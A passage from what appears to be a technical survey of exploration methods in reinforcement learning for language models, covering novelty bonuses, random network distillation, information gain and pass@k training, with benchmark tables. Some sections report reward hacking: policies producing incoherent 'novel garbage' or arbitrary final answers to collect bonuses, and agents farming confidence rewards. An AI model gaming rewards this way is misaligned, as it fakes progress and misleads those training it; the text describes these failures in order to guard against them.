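Tuyls and colleagues first tested the bonus without any training. They sampled thousands of responses to each problem, usually 6,400, picked them one by one in order of novelty, and counted how many the verifier had to check before it found a correct one. This improved verifier efficiency by more than 50% over random picking for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks, covering mathematics, coding and a number puzzle. The benefit was largest on the hardest problems. Weak models gained nothing or did worse, possibly because their hidden states represent the responses less well.

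Selecting responses in this way reduces the number of checks but still requires generating the pool, so it is most useful where checking is expensive. In an experiment with protein sequences, where a real check means laboratory work, the average number of checks fell from 240 to 6.7, though the experiment used two computed quality scores in place of laboratory tests.

The researchers added the bonus to the reward with a weight of 0.01 and computed S afresh from each group of rollouts, so the method rewards variety within the group and does not use earlier batches. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as the GRPO model did with 256. With many attempts, it also matched or beat the base model, while GRPO fell below it. However, the benchmark has only 30 problems, and the researchers used the same problems to choose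 which checkpoint to evaluate. Below 64 attempts, the method was slightly worse than a simpler one that gives larger rewards to less likely correct responses. Each training step took about 1.37 times as long because the base model had to process every response to supply the hidden states.

### Counting with coin flips

Pseudo-counts are another way to extend counts to situations that never repeat exactly. A pseudo-count behaves like a count but also rises when the agent visits similar situations. Early versions derived it from a model of how probable each situation was. Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris (2023) argue in *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that such models are hard to build and sensitive to their settings, and propose a method that needs only ordinary regression.

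Each time the agent visits a situation, the method flips a fair coin, records +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the result from the situation. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction is the average of the flips recorded there. After one visit, the square of that average is 1. After four visits, the average is ±1 with probability 1/8, ±0.5 with probability 1/2, and 0 otherwise, so its expected square is 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. After N visits, the expected square is 1/N. Flipping several coins per visit makes the estimate of 1/N less noisy. Because the network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, visits to one situation also lower the estimate for similar situations.

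*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) applied this network to language models that learn from human preferences. *Count Counts* uses it for RLVR in a method called MERCI. A second copy of the language model reads each response, and a small network on top of it predicts 20 coin flips at every token. The bonus for a response of l tokens is

B = √( (1/l) × Σ estimated 1/N )

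On math problems, the next state is always the text so far plus the chosen token, so only the reward is uncertain. If the reward estimates at different steps are independent, their variances add up, which is why the sum comes before the square root. For 100 steps with a variance of 1 each, the standard deviation of the total is √100 = 10. Adding the 100 standard deviations instead would give 100 and over-reward long responses.

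MERCI then keeps the bonus only for the 30% of tokens with the highest values in each response. It drops isolated peaks and removes tokens in material that doesn't help solve the problem, such as repetition, rare characters and Python code the model can't run. It compares the result with the rest of the group and sets below-average bonuses to zero. Finally, a cap like the one in Cheng and colleagues' entropy method keeps the bonus from changing an advantage by more than half.

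The filters were essential. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with k between 8 and 256 depending on the benchmark.

| Training | Average pass@k | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.8 | 40.5 |
| GRPO, more than twice as many steps | 61.6 | 41.0 |
| GRPO with MERCI | 67.4 | 42.2 |
| MERCI without the filter for irrelevant material | 63.8 | 38.9 |
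| MERCI without the other two filters | 65.6 | 41.2 |
| MERCI with a separate bonus for each token | 63.2 | 39.3 |

The novelty bonus did worse than no bonus when the filter for irrelevant material was removed, and it helped only modestly with every filter in place. On Spider, a database-query test unlike the training data, MERCI raised a Llama model's pass@16 from 82.9 under GRPO to 85.6. The model had scored 94.6 before reinforcement learning, so the bonus recovered less than a quarter of the points lost in training.

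### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues estimate novelty without any count. Their method, random network distillation, uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, so its outputs are arbitrary but fixed. The predictor network trains to reproduce those outputs on everything the agent encounters. The bonus is the squared prediction error:

bonus = ‖ predictor(s) − target(s) ‖²

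The predictor's error is small on familiar inputs, where it has learned to imitate the target, and large on unfamiliar ones. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it was trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are hundreds of steps apart, their best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms, while the best earlier methods without special help had found about half.

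Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, adapted the idea to language models and found that scoring every token separately made performance much worse. One reason is that each partial response counts as a separate input. For example, five responses of 253 to 701 tokens produce 2,434 inputs, of which five are 100 tokens long but only one is 600 tokens long. Because the predictor is trained on few long prefixes, its error on them stays high, and long responses receive larger bonuses. Gao and colleagues instead compute one error for each complete response.

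With this change, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 80.8 to 82.5 on school mathematics and from 38.7 to 47.4 on a hard arithmetic puzzle. The puzzle scores varied by about five points between runs. On AIME 2024, the model solved 12 of 30 problems in 32 attempts, compared with 10 under GRPO. The two networks are tiny, with layers of 16, 8 and 1 units, so their error more likely reflects surface features of the text than differences between ideas.

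### The noisy-TV problem

An agent rewarded whenever it fails to predict what comes next will keep watching a television that shows random static, because the static stays unpredictable however often the agent sees it. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), researchers encountered this problem as early as 1991, soon after the first methods that rewarded agents for prediction errors. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The experiment confirmed that such randomness can be a problem for curious agents.

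An early remedy was to reward improvement in prediction rather than the size of the error, because predictions of static never improve. Burda and colleagues note that measuring this improvement takes a lot of computation. Random network distillation avoids the problem with static by having the predictor guess the target network's output for the current image instead of guessing the next image. That output is a fixed function of the image, so in principle the predictor can always learn it.

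Randomness can still enter through the input. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests this with a grid of 900 cells. In half of them, the agent sees 200 pixels that change at random on every visit. Counting visits to each cell soon shows that the agent has been there before. But the image is almost certainly new each time, so the error of a predictor that receives the pixels can stay high long after the cell has become familiar. The experiment therefore includes two versions of random network distillation, one that receives the cell's position and one that receives the pixels.

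When a language model solves a mathematics problem, the only source of randomness is the policy itself, which can produce a new string of random characters at any time, much as the agent in the maze can change the channel. Tuyls and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem. Their selection method beat random selection on responses sampled in four different ways, but not on responses sampled at a high temperature. They suspect that incoherent text looks novel in the hidden states without being any more likely to be correct. The effect can be worse in training, because the policy learns to produce whatever increases the bonus. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found that adding a novelty bonus to every rollout made training unstable, since the model could raise its reward with "novel garbage".

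### Rewording and responses written for the bonus

A response can be coherent but new only in its wording. Punjwani and Goldblum saw signs of this when they added random network distillation to DAPO. The model's vocabulary became more varied, but its mathematical accuracy fell slightly. Averaged hidden states should be less sensitive to wording than raw text, but none of the experiments above shows how much less. Tuyls and colleagues report that their trained model's responses were less probable under the base model than GRPO's were, and take this as a sign of new behaviour, though unusual phrasing would also make the responses less probable.

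Answer counts have the opposite weakness. Rewording a solution does not increase the bonus because the answer stays the same, but a completely different method that reaches the same answer also counts as a repeat. The bonus therefore encourages the policy to look for new answers to problems it has not solved, but not for a second way to solve problems it has already solved.

Answer counts are also easy to exploit, because a policy can repeat its usual reasoning and write an arbitrary number at the end. Song and colleagues prevent this by leaving the answer's tokens out of the update, so that the bonus can change only the reasoning. They also give no bonus when every rollout in a batch is correct, because the ordinary advantages there are all zero and the negative bonus for a frequent answer would push the policy away from the correct answer. MERCI relies on its filters and its cap, but filters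 catch only the tricks their designers thought of, and they have to change with the task.

### Whether wrong responses should earn a bonus

A more general defence is to reward novelty only in correct responses. *ExTra* (2026) does this by storing earlier responses to each prompt as sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) and giving a correct response a bonus for differing from them. Incoherent text then earns no bonus unless it ends in the right answer. But the policy also gets no bonus on problems it has never solved, where exploration matters most.

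Gao and colleagues do the opposite and give the bonus only to wrong responses. They reason that hard problems produce mostly failures, so the policy needs encouragement to try something else there. They add the bonus after computing the advantage so that it can't turn a correct response's advantage negative. It can still turn a failure's advantage positive. In a group of eight responses with one success, each failure has an advantage of −0.38, so a bonus above 0.38 makes a wrong response more likely. Their formula sets no upper limit on the bonus.

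Tuyls and colleagues give the novelty bonus to both correct and wrong responses, except when every response in the group is wrong, because a bonus in those groups made results worse. In such a group, the bonus would lead GRPO to reinforce the more unusual mistakes, as with the perplexity bonus in the previous section. The effect can be strong even if the bonus has a small weight, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of eight wrong responses is slightly more novel than the other seven, which are equally novel, it receives an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct response among seven wrong ones.

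## Information gain as a signal for exploration

Information gain scores an action by how much its result is expected to reduce uncertainty about a particular unknown, such as which part of a machine has failed or what a user prefers. A novelty bonus rewards any attempt that differs from earlier ones, even if the policy learns nothing from the result. Information gain suits agents better than models that write a single answer, because an agent can ask questions or run tests and use the results before it commits to an answer.

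### Eight possible faults

A belief assigns a probability to each possible value of the unknown. The information gain of an action is the entropy of the belief before the action minus the expected entropy after it:

IG = H(belief now) − Σ P(result) × H(belief after that result)

The sum is over the possible results. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

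Suppose a machine has one of eight equally likely faults, so the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A test that shows whether the fault is among the first four leaves four possibilities either way. The entropy falls to 2 bits, so the information gain is 1 bit. A test for a single fault finds it one time in eight, which leaves no uncertainty. The other seven times, seven possibilities remain and the entropy is 2.81 bits. The expected entropy after this test is 7/8 × 2.81 = 2.46 bits, so the expected gain is 0.54 bits. A coin toss gains nothing because its result is unrelated to the fault, so the entropy stays at 3 bits.

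| Action | Uncertainty about the result | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Test for the first four faults | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The same test, if it is wrong 10% of the time | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Test for one fault | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Repeat of a reliable test | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 1 bit | 0 |

The gain also equals the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if the fault were known. For the coin, that is 1 − 1 = 0. The mutual information between several policies, described earlier, has the same form. A novelty signal can't detect the problem with the coin either, because random tosses keep producing new sequences, like the static in the noisy-TV problem.

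### Choosing comparisons for human raters

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater chooses between two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. Each comparison costs money, so developers want to show raters the pairs that would teach the reward model most. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) provided early evidence that choosing pairs this way greatly reduces the amount of feedback needed.

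Their reward model consisted of ten small networks on top of a language model. Training kept each network close to its own random starting weights, so the networks could continue to disagree where there was little data. For each prompt, the language model wrote 100 responses and a selection rule picked two of them to show the rater. Dwaracherla and colleagues compared two rules that use the disagreement:

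- Infomax computes each network's predicted probability that the rater will prefer the first response of a pair, and picks the pair for which these predictions vary most.
- Double Thompson sampling draws one network at random and takes the response it scores highest, then draws again until it gets a different response for the second place. After 30 failed draws, it picks the second response at random.

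This variance, like the mutual information between policies, is zero for a pair when every network gives each option a 50% chance of being preferred. It is a proxy for information gain that doesn't require calculating entropy.

Double Thompson sampling matched the performance that random pairs reached after 30,000 comparisons, using about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it uses comparisons on responses that earlier feedback has shown to be poor, because their exact scores are still uncertain. Double Thompson sampling mostly ignores such responses, since it selects a response only when a network ranks it highest.

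These experiments used a simulated rater, and the language model never changed. The system returned whichever of 100 responses the reward model scored highest. In the same group's later work, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy alongside a reward model with 100 small networks. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and the simulated rater saw the pair with the highest variance. For one prompt, which asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

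With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched a conventional one that used 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold reduction at one million comparisons, but this is an extrapolation from fitted curves. The tenfold reduction comes only partly from the selection rule. The conventional method collected all its comparisons from the starting model, whereas the new one updated both models after every 64 comparisons. The new method also added a small positive constant to each training signal, which prevented a collapse in performance. A version with these changes but random pairs already did much better than the conventional method. The later study used the variance rule that had performed worse in 2024 and did not test it against double Thompson sampling, so which rule works better at this scale is unknown.

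### Rewarding changes in belief

An agent that questions a user over many turns normally receives one reward at the end, which does not show which questions helped. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, add a reward at each turn for any increase in the agent's belief in the true answer. They trained models to play Twenty Questions, in which the agent has to identify a secret word. After each reply, they measured the probability b that the model assigned to the secret word and computed

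change in belief = log( b after the reply / b before it )

In the machine example, the four-and-four test doubles the true fault's probability from 1/8 to 1/4, which gives a reward of 1 bit. The test for one fault gives 3 bits if it finds the fault and log₂(8/7) ≈ 0.19 bits if it doesn't, for an average of 0.54 bits. The reward therefore equals information gain on average if the agent's beliefs are accurate, but in a single episode it also depends on luck.

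Auzina and colleagues set negative changes in confidence to zero so that the agent is not penalised for temporary drops. In principle, an agent could then collect reward repeatedly by losing and regaining confidence. They limit this risk by giving the confidence reward a small weight, keeping the reward for winning, and penalising long games and repeated questions.

With 4 billion parameters, the trained model won 33.7% of games, compared with 24.4% for a model trained mainly on the final outcome. With 1.7 billion, the win rates were 24.8% and 16.5%. The models also had higher pass@k than their starting versions up to k = 128, so training did not narrow them in the way described earlier. However, some of the improvement may come from assigning credit more finely, because the new method also computed a separate advantage for each turn, while the comparison method used one for the whole game.

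The method rewards lucky guesses because it depends on the true answer. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a simulator to compute what the evidence supports. In one of its tasks, an object is under one of four cups. If the agent lifts cups 1 and 3 without finding it, cups 2 and 4 are equally likely, so a guess of cup 4 would receive an outcome reward half the time. The paper's method instead compares each action with that of a teacher that uses only these probabilities and looks ahead to what each further action could reveal. Lifting another cup scores about 0, and answering "cup 4" scores −7.42 whether or not the object is there.

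This reward improved three vision-language models by an average of 17.1% across three benchmarks, while training on the final outcome made them worse on average. The models learned to wait for enough evidence before answering, but not to look for it more efficiently. On one benchmark, the share of episodes in which they answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51%, yet each step added about as much evidence as before. Before training, when the evidence was insufficient, the models committed to an answer in 3% to 68% of cases despite having just listed several possible ones, depending on the model and benchmark. After training, this fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%.

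Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, use a substitute that needs much less computation. They define the information in an agent's memory as log |s|, where |s| is the number of distinct observations so far. If a new observation exactly matches an earlier one, |s| does not grow and the agent receives a penalty of one fortieth of the reward for success. Although the formula describes a gain in information, the method does not represent beliefs about anything unknown, so in practice it is a novelty signal within one episode. It would treat the two fault tests alike, and it would never penalise an agent for reading a stream of random numbers.

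The penalty works well where agents waste time in loops. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, a failed action always returns the same message, so every failure after the first is penalised. Dupty and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps, one with the penalty and one without. In unfamiliar rooms, the penalty reduced repeated observations from 61.8% to 36.6% of steps and raised the share of episodes in which the agent found the target object from 64.8% to 85.9%. A longer run succeeded in 94.0% of ALFWorld tasks. The penalty may work less well where the same situation can produce differently worded messages, because it applies only to exact repeats.

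### Information self-locking

Asking a good question helps only if the agent uses the reply. Suppose a question would raise the chance of a correct final answer from 50% to 100% for an agent that always uses the reply. If the agent uses replies only one time in ten, the question raises its chance to just 55%, so a reward for the final answer does little to reinforce asking it. An agent that asks uninformative questions also gets few useful replies to learn from. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this trap information self-locking. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that when an agent is weak at both asking questions and using replies, one update can improve its questions only in proportion to how well it already uses replies.

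In their experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained to infer users' preferences and to diagnose patients. Its reward rose, but its questions did not become more informative. When the researchers kept the questions fixed and had a stronger model or a hand-written rule interpret the replies, rewards depended much more on how informative the questions were. The agent's own poor interpretation had therefore made informative questions seem less useful than they were.

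In another test, replacing every patient's reply with "Unknown" lowered the agent's accuracy from 41.3% to 30.5% before reinforcement learning, but only from 61.0% to 55.5% after it. The trained agent was more accurate but relied less on what patients told it. It also kept its first judgement more often.

The proposed remedy, AREW, labels each step as helpful or unhelpful. A question is helpful if it draws out new information, and a belief update is helpful if it raises confidence in the true answer. AREW adds a bonus to the advantages of helpful steps and subtracts the same total from those of unhelpful steps. With two helpful and three unhelpful steps, each helpful step's advantage rises by 1/2 of a chosen weight, and each unhelpful step's advantage falls by 1/3 of that weight. The table shows scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

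| Task | PPO | Labels for questions | Labels for questions and belief updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring preferences, three attributes per question | 18.3 | 32.0 | 80.3 |
| Medical diagnosis | 50.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| Troubleshooting, easy | 37.3 | 43.7 | 41.0 |
| Troubleshooting, hard | 21.3 | 36.0 | 42.3 |

Labelling belief updates as well as questions usually helped further, as expected if each skill limits the other. Zou and colleagues also tested the method with wrong labels. On the preference task, the score fell to 40.0 with 10% of the labels flipped but was 65.0 with 20% flipped. With half flipped, which makes the labels random, it was still 30.3. These uneven results suggest that scores vary a lot between runs, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. Self-locking also appeared with GRPO, so sampling more rollouts does not remove it.

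### How well models explore unaided

A model that already explored well would have less need for an added signal. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether models do explore well, using three search tasks that each contain an easy but mediocre solution as a trap. In the first task, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has many low hills and one tall, narrow peak. In the second, it explores a tree whose most promising branches soon stop improving. In the third, it searches for true-or-false settings that satisfy hidden conditions. The paper compared the models with programs a few lines long. On the hidden curve, the program spreads 80% of its queries over the whole range and uses the rest near the best point found.

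| Method, with 48 queries in total | Hidden curve | Tree | Hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one run | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best of four runs of 12 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5, one run | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, best of four runs of 12 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The best possible score is 1. An ideal agent would gain nothing from splitting its budget into separate runs, since it could make the same 48 queries in one run. The models often gained a lot, which suggests that they commit too early to what they find first and that starting over helps. Replacing the full history with periodic summaries also helped, raising the Qwen model's score on the hidden curve from 0.33 to as much as 0.62. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, but smaller models also did worse than the programs even when they reasoned for longer.

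In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents explore when they have no task to complete. They placed agents in three text-based environments for up to 100 steps and told them to learn as much as possible. Their measure, exploration checkpoint coverage, is the share of a fixed list of places, objects and possible actions that the agent discovers. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 89.5%, GPT-4.1 49.3%, and three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters between 22% and 31%, so not all language models explore poorly. Training a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on task success alone reduced its coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%.

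Ye and colleagues then rewarded coverage directly in one of every six rollouts. The same model's average success rate rose to 77.2%, from 73.9% with task rewards alone, and reached 79.5% when the agent could explore before receiving its task. Whether exploration helped depended on its quality. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5's exploration raised a fixed 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate by 8.6 points on average, but notes from the small open models lowered it slightly.

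Capable models can still explore badly when they plan experiments. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* asked five frontier models to pick batches of experiments from seven datasets. Their reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases, but this stated intent had little relation to how novel their choices were, and they kept choosing candidates close to those already in the prompt. Explicit instructions to explore changed none of the exploration measures. Giving the models a statistical tool that estimated uncertainty moved their choices about halfway towards those of methods that seek out uncertainty. When the researchers also removed earlier results from the prompt, so that the models could use them only through the tool, the choices became about as uncertainty-seeking as those of Thompson sampling. This shift had no consistent effect on how good the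 discovered candidates were. On some datasets, staying near known good candidates may be the better strategy.

### Limits of the signal

Measuring information gain requires an explicit belief about which answers are likely, and few tasks provide one. Sin and colleagues could compute exact probabilities because their simulator lists every possible hidden answer. Nobody can list every possible proof of a theorem or every possible cause of an unexplained experimental result. For such problems, researchers have to use a substitute, such as disagreement among networks or the probability that a model assigns to a phrase.

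That substitute can be wrong. Suppose an agent gives one fault a probability of 93% and each of the other seven 1%. The entropy of its belief is 0.56 bits, so it expects no test to gain more than that, even if the favoured fault is the wrong one. An overconfident agent therefore stops investigating too early. Rewarding an agent for lowering the entropy of its own belief would make this worse, because it could earn the reward by becoming confident without evidence. Auzina and colleagues avoid this by measuring the agent's belief in the true answer, so their method only works for training tasks with known answers.

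Models can also change their beliefs too much. A rational agent cannot predict which way its belief will move, because it would already have made that change. The biochemical study applied this test to its models and found that they overreacted to new data. Rewards based on such beliefs would reinforce changes that the evidence did not justify.

Calculating information gain can take a lot of computation because it covers every candidate action and every possible result. With 16 responses per prompt, Asghari and colleagues compare 120 pairs using 100 networks, which takes 12,000 predictions. This is manageable because the networks are small and share one large model, adding less than 5% to its size. An agent choosing among web searches would have to predict the contents of pages it has not seen and work out how each page would change its beliefs.

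Even a correct estimate of information gain can favour useless facts. Suppose faults 1 to 4 require a new pump and faults 5 to 8 require a new valve. A test that separates odd-numbered from even-numbered faults gives 1 bit of information about the fault but none about which part to replace. The unknown in the formula should therefore be the decision the agent has to make, but in open-ended work that decision may not be clear in advance.

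Information gain can also undervalue rare successes, which matter most in RLVR. If a response has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct, checking it gains an average of only 0.011 bits about whether it is correct, compared with 1 bit for a response with an even chance. Yet finding a rare correct response could let training reinforce that solution for the first time. Information gain does not include this benefit because it measures only the reduction in uncertainty about whether the response is correct.

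### Is sampling a form of curiosity?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that most current agents explore only by chance. Raising the temperature, drawing more samples or searching a tree of possible responses changes a model's outputs but does not help it predict how its environment will respond. They call an agent "curious" only if it predicts those responses, improves its predictions from what it observes, chooses actions by how much it expects them to improve its predictions, and keeps what it has learned after the observations have left its context. For open-ended work, they add a fifth condition, that the agent decides for itself what to investigate.

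One example is an agent studying a new material. An agent that explores by chance proposes varied hypotheses and tests them in any order. A curious agent works out what each hypothesis predicts and runs the experiment that best distinguishes between them, which amounts to maximising information gain. By this standard, the perplexity bonus in *CDE* is not curiosity, because it depends only on the model's own text.

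One objection is that language models already learn within a conversation, since their predictions improve as observations accumulate in the context. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may meet the first two conditions, but reply that such a model does not choose actions in order to learn and loses the improvement when the context ends. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters permanently, but usually between episodes, which is too late to guide the agent's next action.

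The condition about choosing actions is the most useful part of the argument because researchers can test it. When two actions have similar value for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and that preference should disappear when researchers switch off its learning signal. The requirement to retain knowledge beyond the context is harder to justify as part of exploration, because an agent that finds the machine's fault with three well-chosen tests has explored efficiently even if it remembers nothing the next day. The criticism of sampling also applies less to mathematics problems with an answer checker. The environment in these problems returns only whether each response is correct, so a policy can learn which solutions work without predicting anything else about the world.

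## Verified outcomes as a signal for exploration

On tasks with an answer checker or a test suite, the verifier supplies the reward that training exploits, and its results can also guide exploration. A correct rollout with a low probability under the policy shows that an unusual approach works, and a problem solved once in twenty attempts shows where more sampling may help.

### Rewarding rare successes

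GRPO gives every correct rollout in a group the same advantage, but the updates do not raise their probabilities equally. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) trained a theorem-proving model on about 9,600 problems in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts only valid proofs, and compared the probability of each correct proof before and after training. GRPO often raised the probability of proofs that were already likely, but almost never raised that of the least likely ones. Nothing in the GRPO objective favours likely proofs, so He et al. suspect that this "rank bias" comes from the optimiser.

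The bias matters most when a model gets many attempts. Suppose training multiplies a problem's success rate by 1.2. If the rate was 1 in 512, pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%, while pass@1 barely changes. If the rate was one half, pass@512 was already practically 100%. Improving pass@512 therefore depends on reinforcing correct solutions that the model finds only about once in 512 attempts.

To counter the bias, He and colleagues reduce the reward for likely successes:

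r_i = R_i × ( 1 − 0.25 × (G − rank_i) / G )

R_i is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for a wrong one. G is the group size, and rank_i runs from 0 for the most probable rollout in the group to G − 1 for the least probable. With this "unlikeliness reward", a correct rollout in a group of eight earns 0.75 if it was the most probable and 0.97 if it was the least probable. If these two are the group's only successes, their advantages are +1.42 and +2.00, compared with +1.73 each without the rank adjustment. Training skips groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, so differences in rank alone never cause an update.

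It can still make a correct proof less likely. If 31 of 32 rollouts succeed, the average reward is about 0.84, so the most probable proof, which earns at most 0.76, gets a negative advantage. This may help explain why the number of distinct proofs fell early in training but later recovered.

The table shows how many training problems each method solved in one pass, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Method | Problems solved, of 9,600 |
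|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| GRPO with unlikeliness reward | 8,023 |
| Both changes | 8,065 |

The last three runs also used a stronger KL penalty, which on its own prevented drops in pass@k at large k but barely improved on the starting model. A second update per batch helped almost as much as the unlikeliness reward. He et al. explain that the first update can push likely proofs past the clipping limit, so later updates act mainly on less likely ones. In ordinary mathematics, however, Jin et al. found that extra updates lowered entropy and pass@64, so they may not help on other tasks.

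The unlikeliness reward slightly lowered pass@1 and pass@2. The proofs were at most 512 tokens long, and the method may behave differently with long reasoning. Tuyls and colleagues compared the unlikeliness reward, as a simpler alternative, with their elliptical bonus on ordinary mathematics. Across three benchmarks, their bonus matched the unlikeliness reward's pass@256 with about a quarter to a half as many attempts.

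### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Another approach is to train directly for pass@k. For a problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its derivative with respect to p is

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

For one problem, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of p, the probability that a single sample is correct, multiplied by a weight of k(1 − p)^(k − 1). At k = 8, this weight is about 7.5 for p = 0.01 and 0.06 for p = 0.5, so training on pass@k puts more emphasis on hard problems.

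The size of the update also depends on the gradient of p, which is small when successes are rare. If p depends on a single parameter, the log-odds log(p / (1 − p)), the derivative of p with respect to that parameter is p(1 − p). Multiplying this by the weight gives the pass@8 column below.

| Success rate p | Gradient of p | Gradient of pass@8 | Gradient of log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.999 |
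| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.074 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.016 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.00000007 | 0.1 |

The ordinary gradient is largest for problems the model solves half the time, and the pass@8 gradient is largest for problems it solves about one time in nine. The pass@8 gradient shrinks for problems it solves less often than that.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising log p, which weights each problem by 1/p. Because 1/p = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …, the gradient of log p is the sum of the pass@k gradients for every k, each divided by k. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides the result by that average, whereas GRPO divides it by the standard deviation. With one success in eight, the success gets an advantage of +7 and each failure −1, compared with +2.65 and −0.38 in GRPO. The last column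 of the table assumes unlimited sampling, but with a finite group, a problem with no successes still contributes nothing to the gradient. In mathematics, models trained with this method needed up to 20 times fewer attempts than GRPO models to reach the same performance.

### Pass@k training in practice

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, combine the pass@k objective with GRPO's normalisation. They consider every possible set of k rollouts from a group and give a set a reward of 1 if it contains a success. They normalise these rewards as GRPO does, then give each rollout the average advantage of the sets that contain it. Exact formulas replace the enumeration. For eight rollouts and k = 4, they give:

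| Successes in the group | GRPO, success | GRPO, failure | Pass@4 training, success | Pass@4 training, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.52 | −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0 | 0 |

With five successes, every set of four rollouts contains at least one correct one, so the problem no longer affects the policy. With 32 rollouts, the total size of the advantages peaks when 25% of rollouts are correct for k = 4 and when 12.5% are correct for k = 8. In GRPO, it peaks at 50%.

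Chen and colleagues tested the method on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles in seven categories:

| Training | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@k | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary reward | 12.9 | 21.3 | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| Pass@k reward | 17.9 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Pass@k reward, then ordinary | 30.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 57.9 |

The two-stage method seems to help most where ordinary training makes little progress. Much of the smaller model's improvement in the second stage came from cryptography puzzles, where its pass@1 rose from 14.0 to 96.9. Ordinary training had reached only 1.2. The larger model scored 95.8 on these puzzles with ordinary training, and it gained just 1.6 points overall from the two-stage method.

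Pass@k training can also lower pass@1. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with a pass@8 objective. Averaged over five runs, pass@8 rose from 83.8 to 85.5, while pass@1 fell from 70.1 to 67.7.

The gradients of the two objectives point in the same direction on any single problem, but the objectives can conflict across problems because all problems share the same parameters. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard problem from 5% to 6% and lowers it on an easy one from 90% to 88%. Average pass@1 falls by half a point, but average pass@8 rises by almost three points, since eight attempts at the easy problem still almost always include a success. In the experiment, the gradients of pass@1 and pass@8 began to point in opposing directions early in training. The starting model already solved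 70% of problems on one try, so its pass@1 had further to fall than that of the puzzle models that Chen and colleagues trained, which may explain the different results.

### Graded rewards and max@k

Some verifiers return a score, such as the share of tests that a program passes. For these, the counterpart of pass@k is max@k, the expected highest score among k attempts. A mediocre program earns credit only if no other attempt in its set scores higher. This could help with the problem Huang and colleagues described, where training settles on good responses and the model stops producing the best one.

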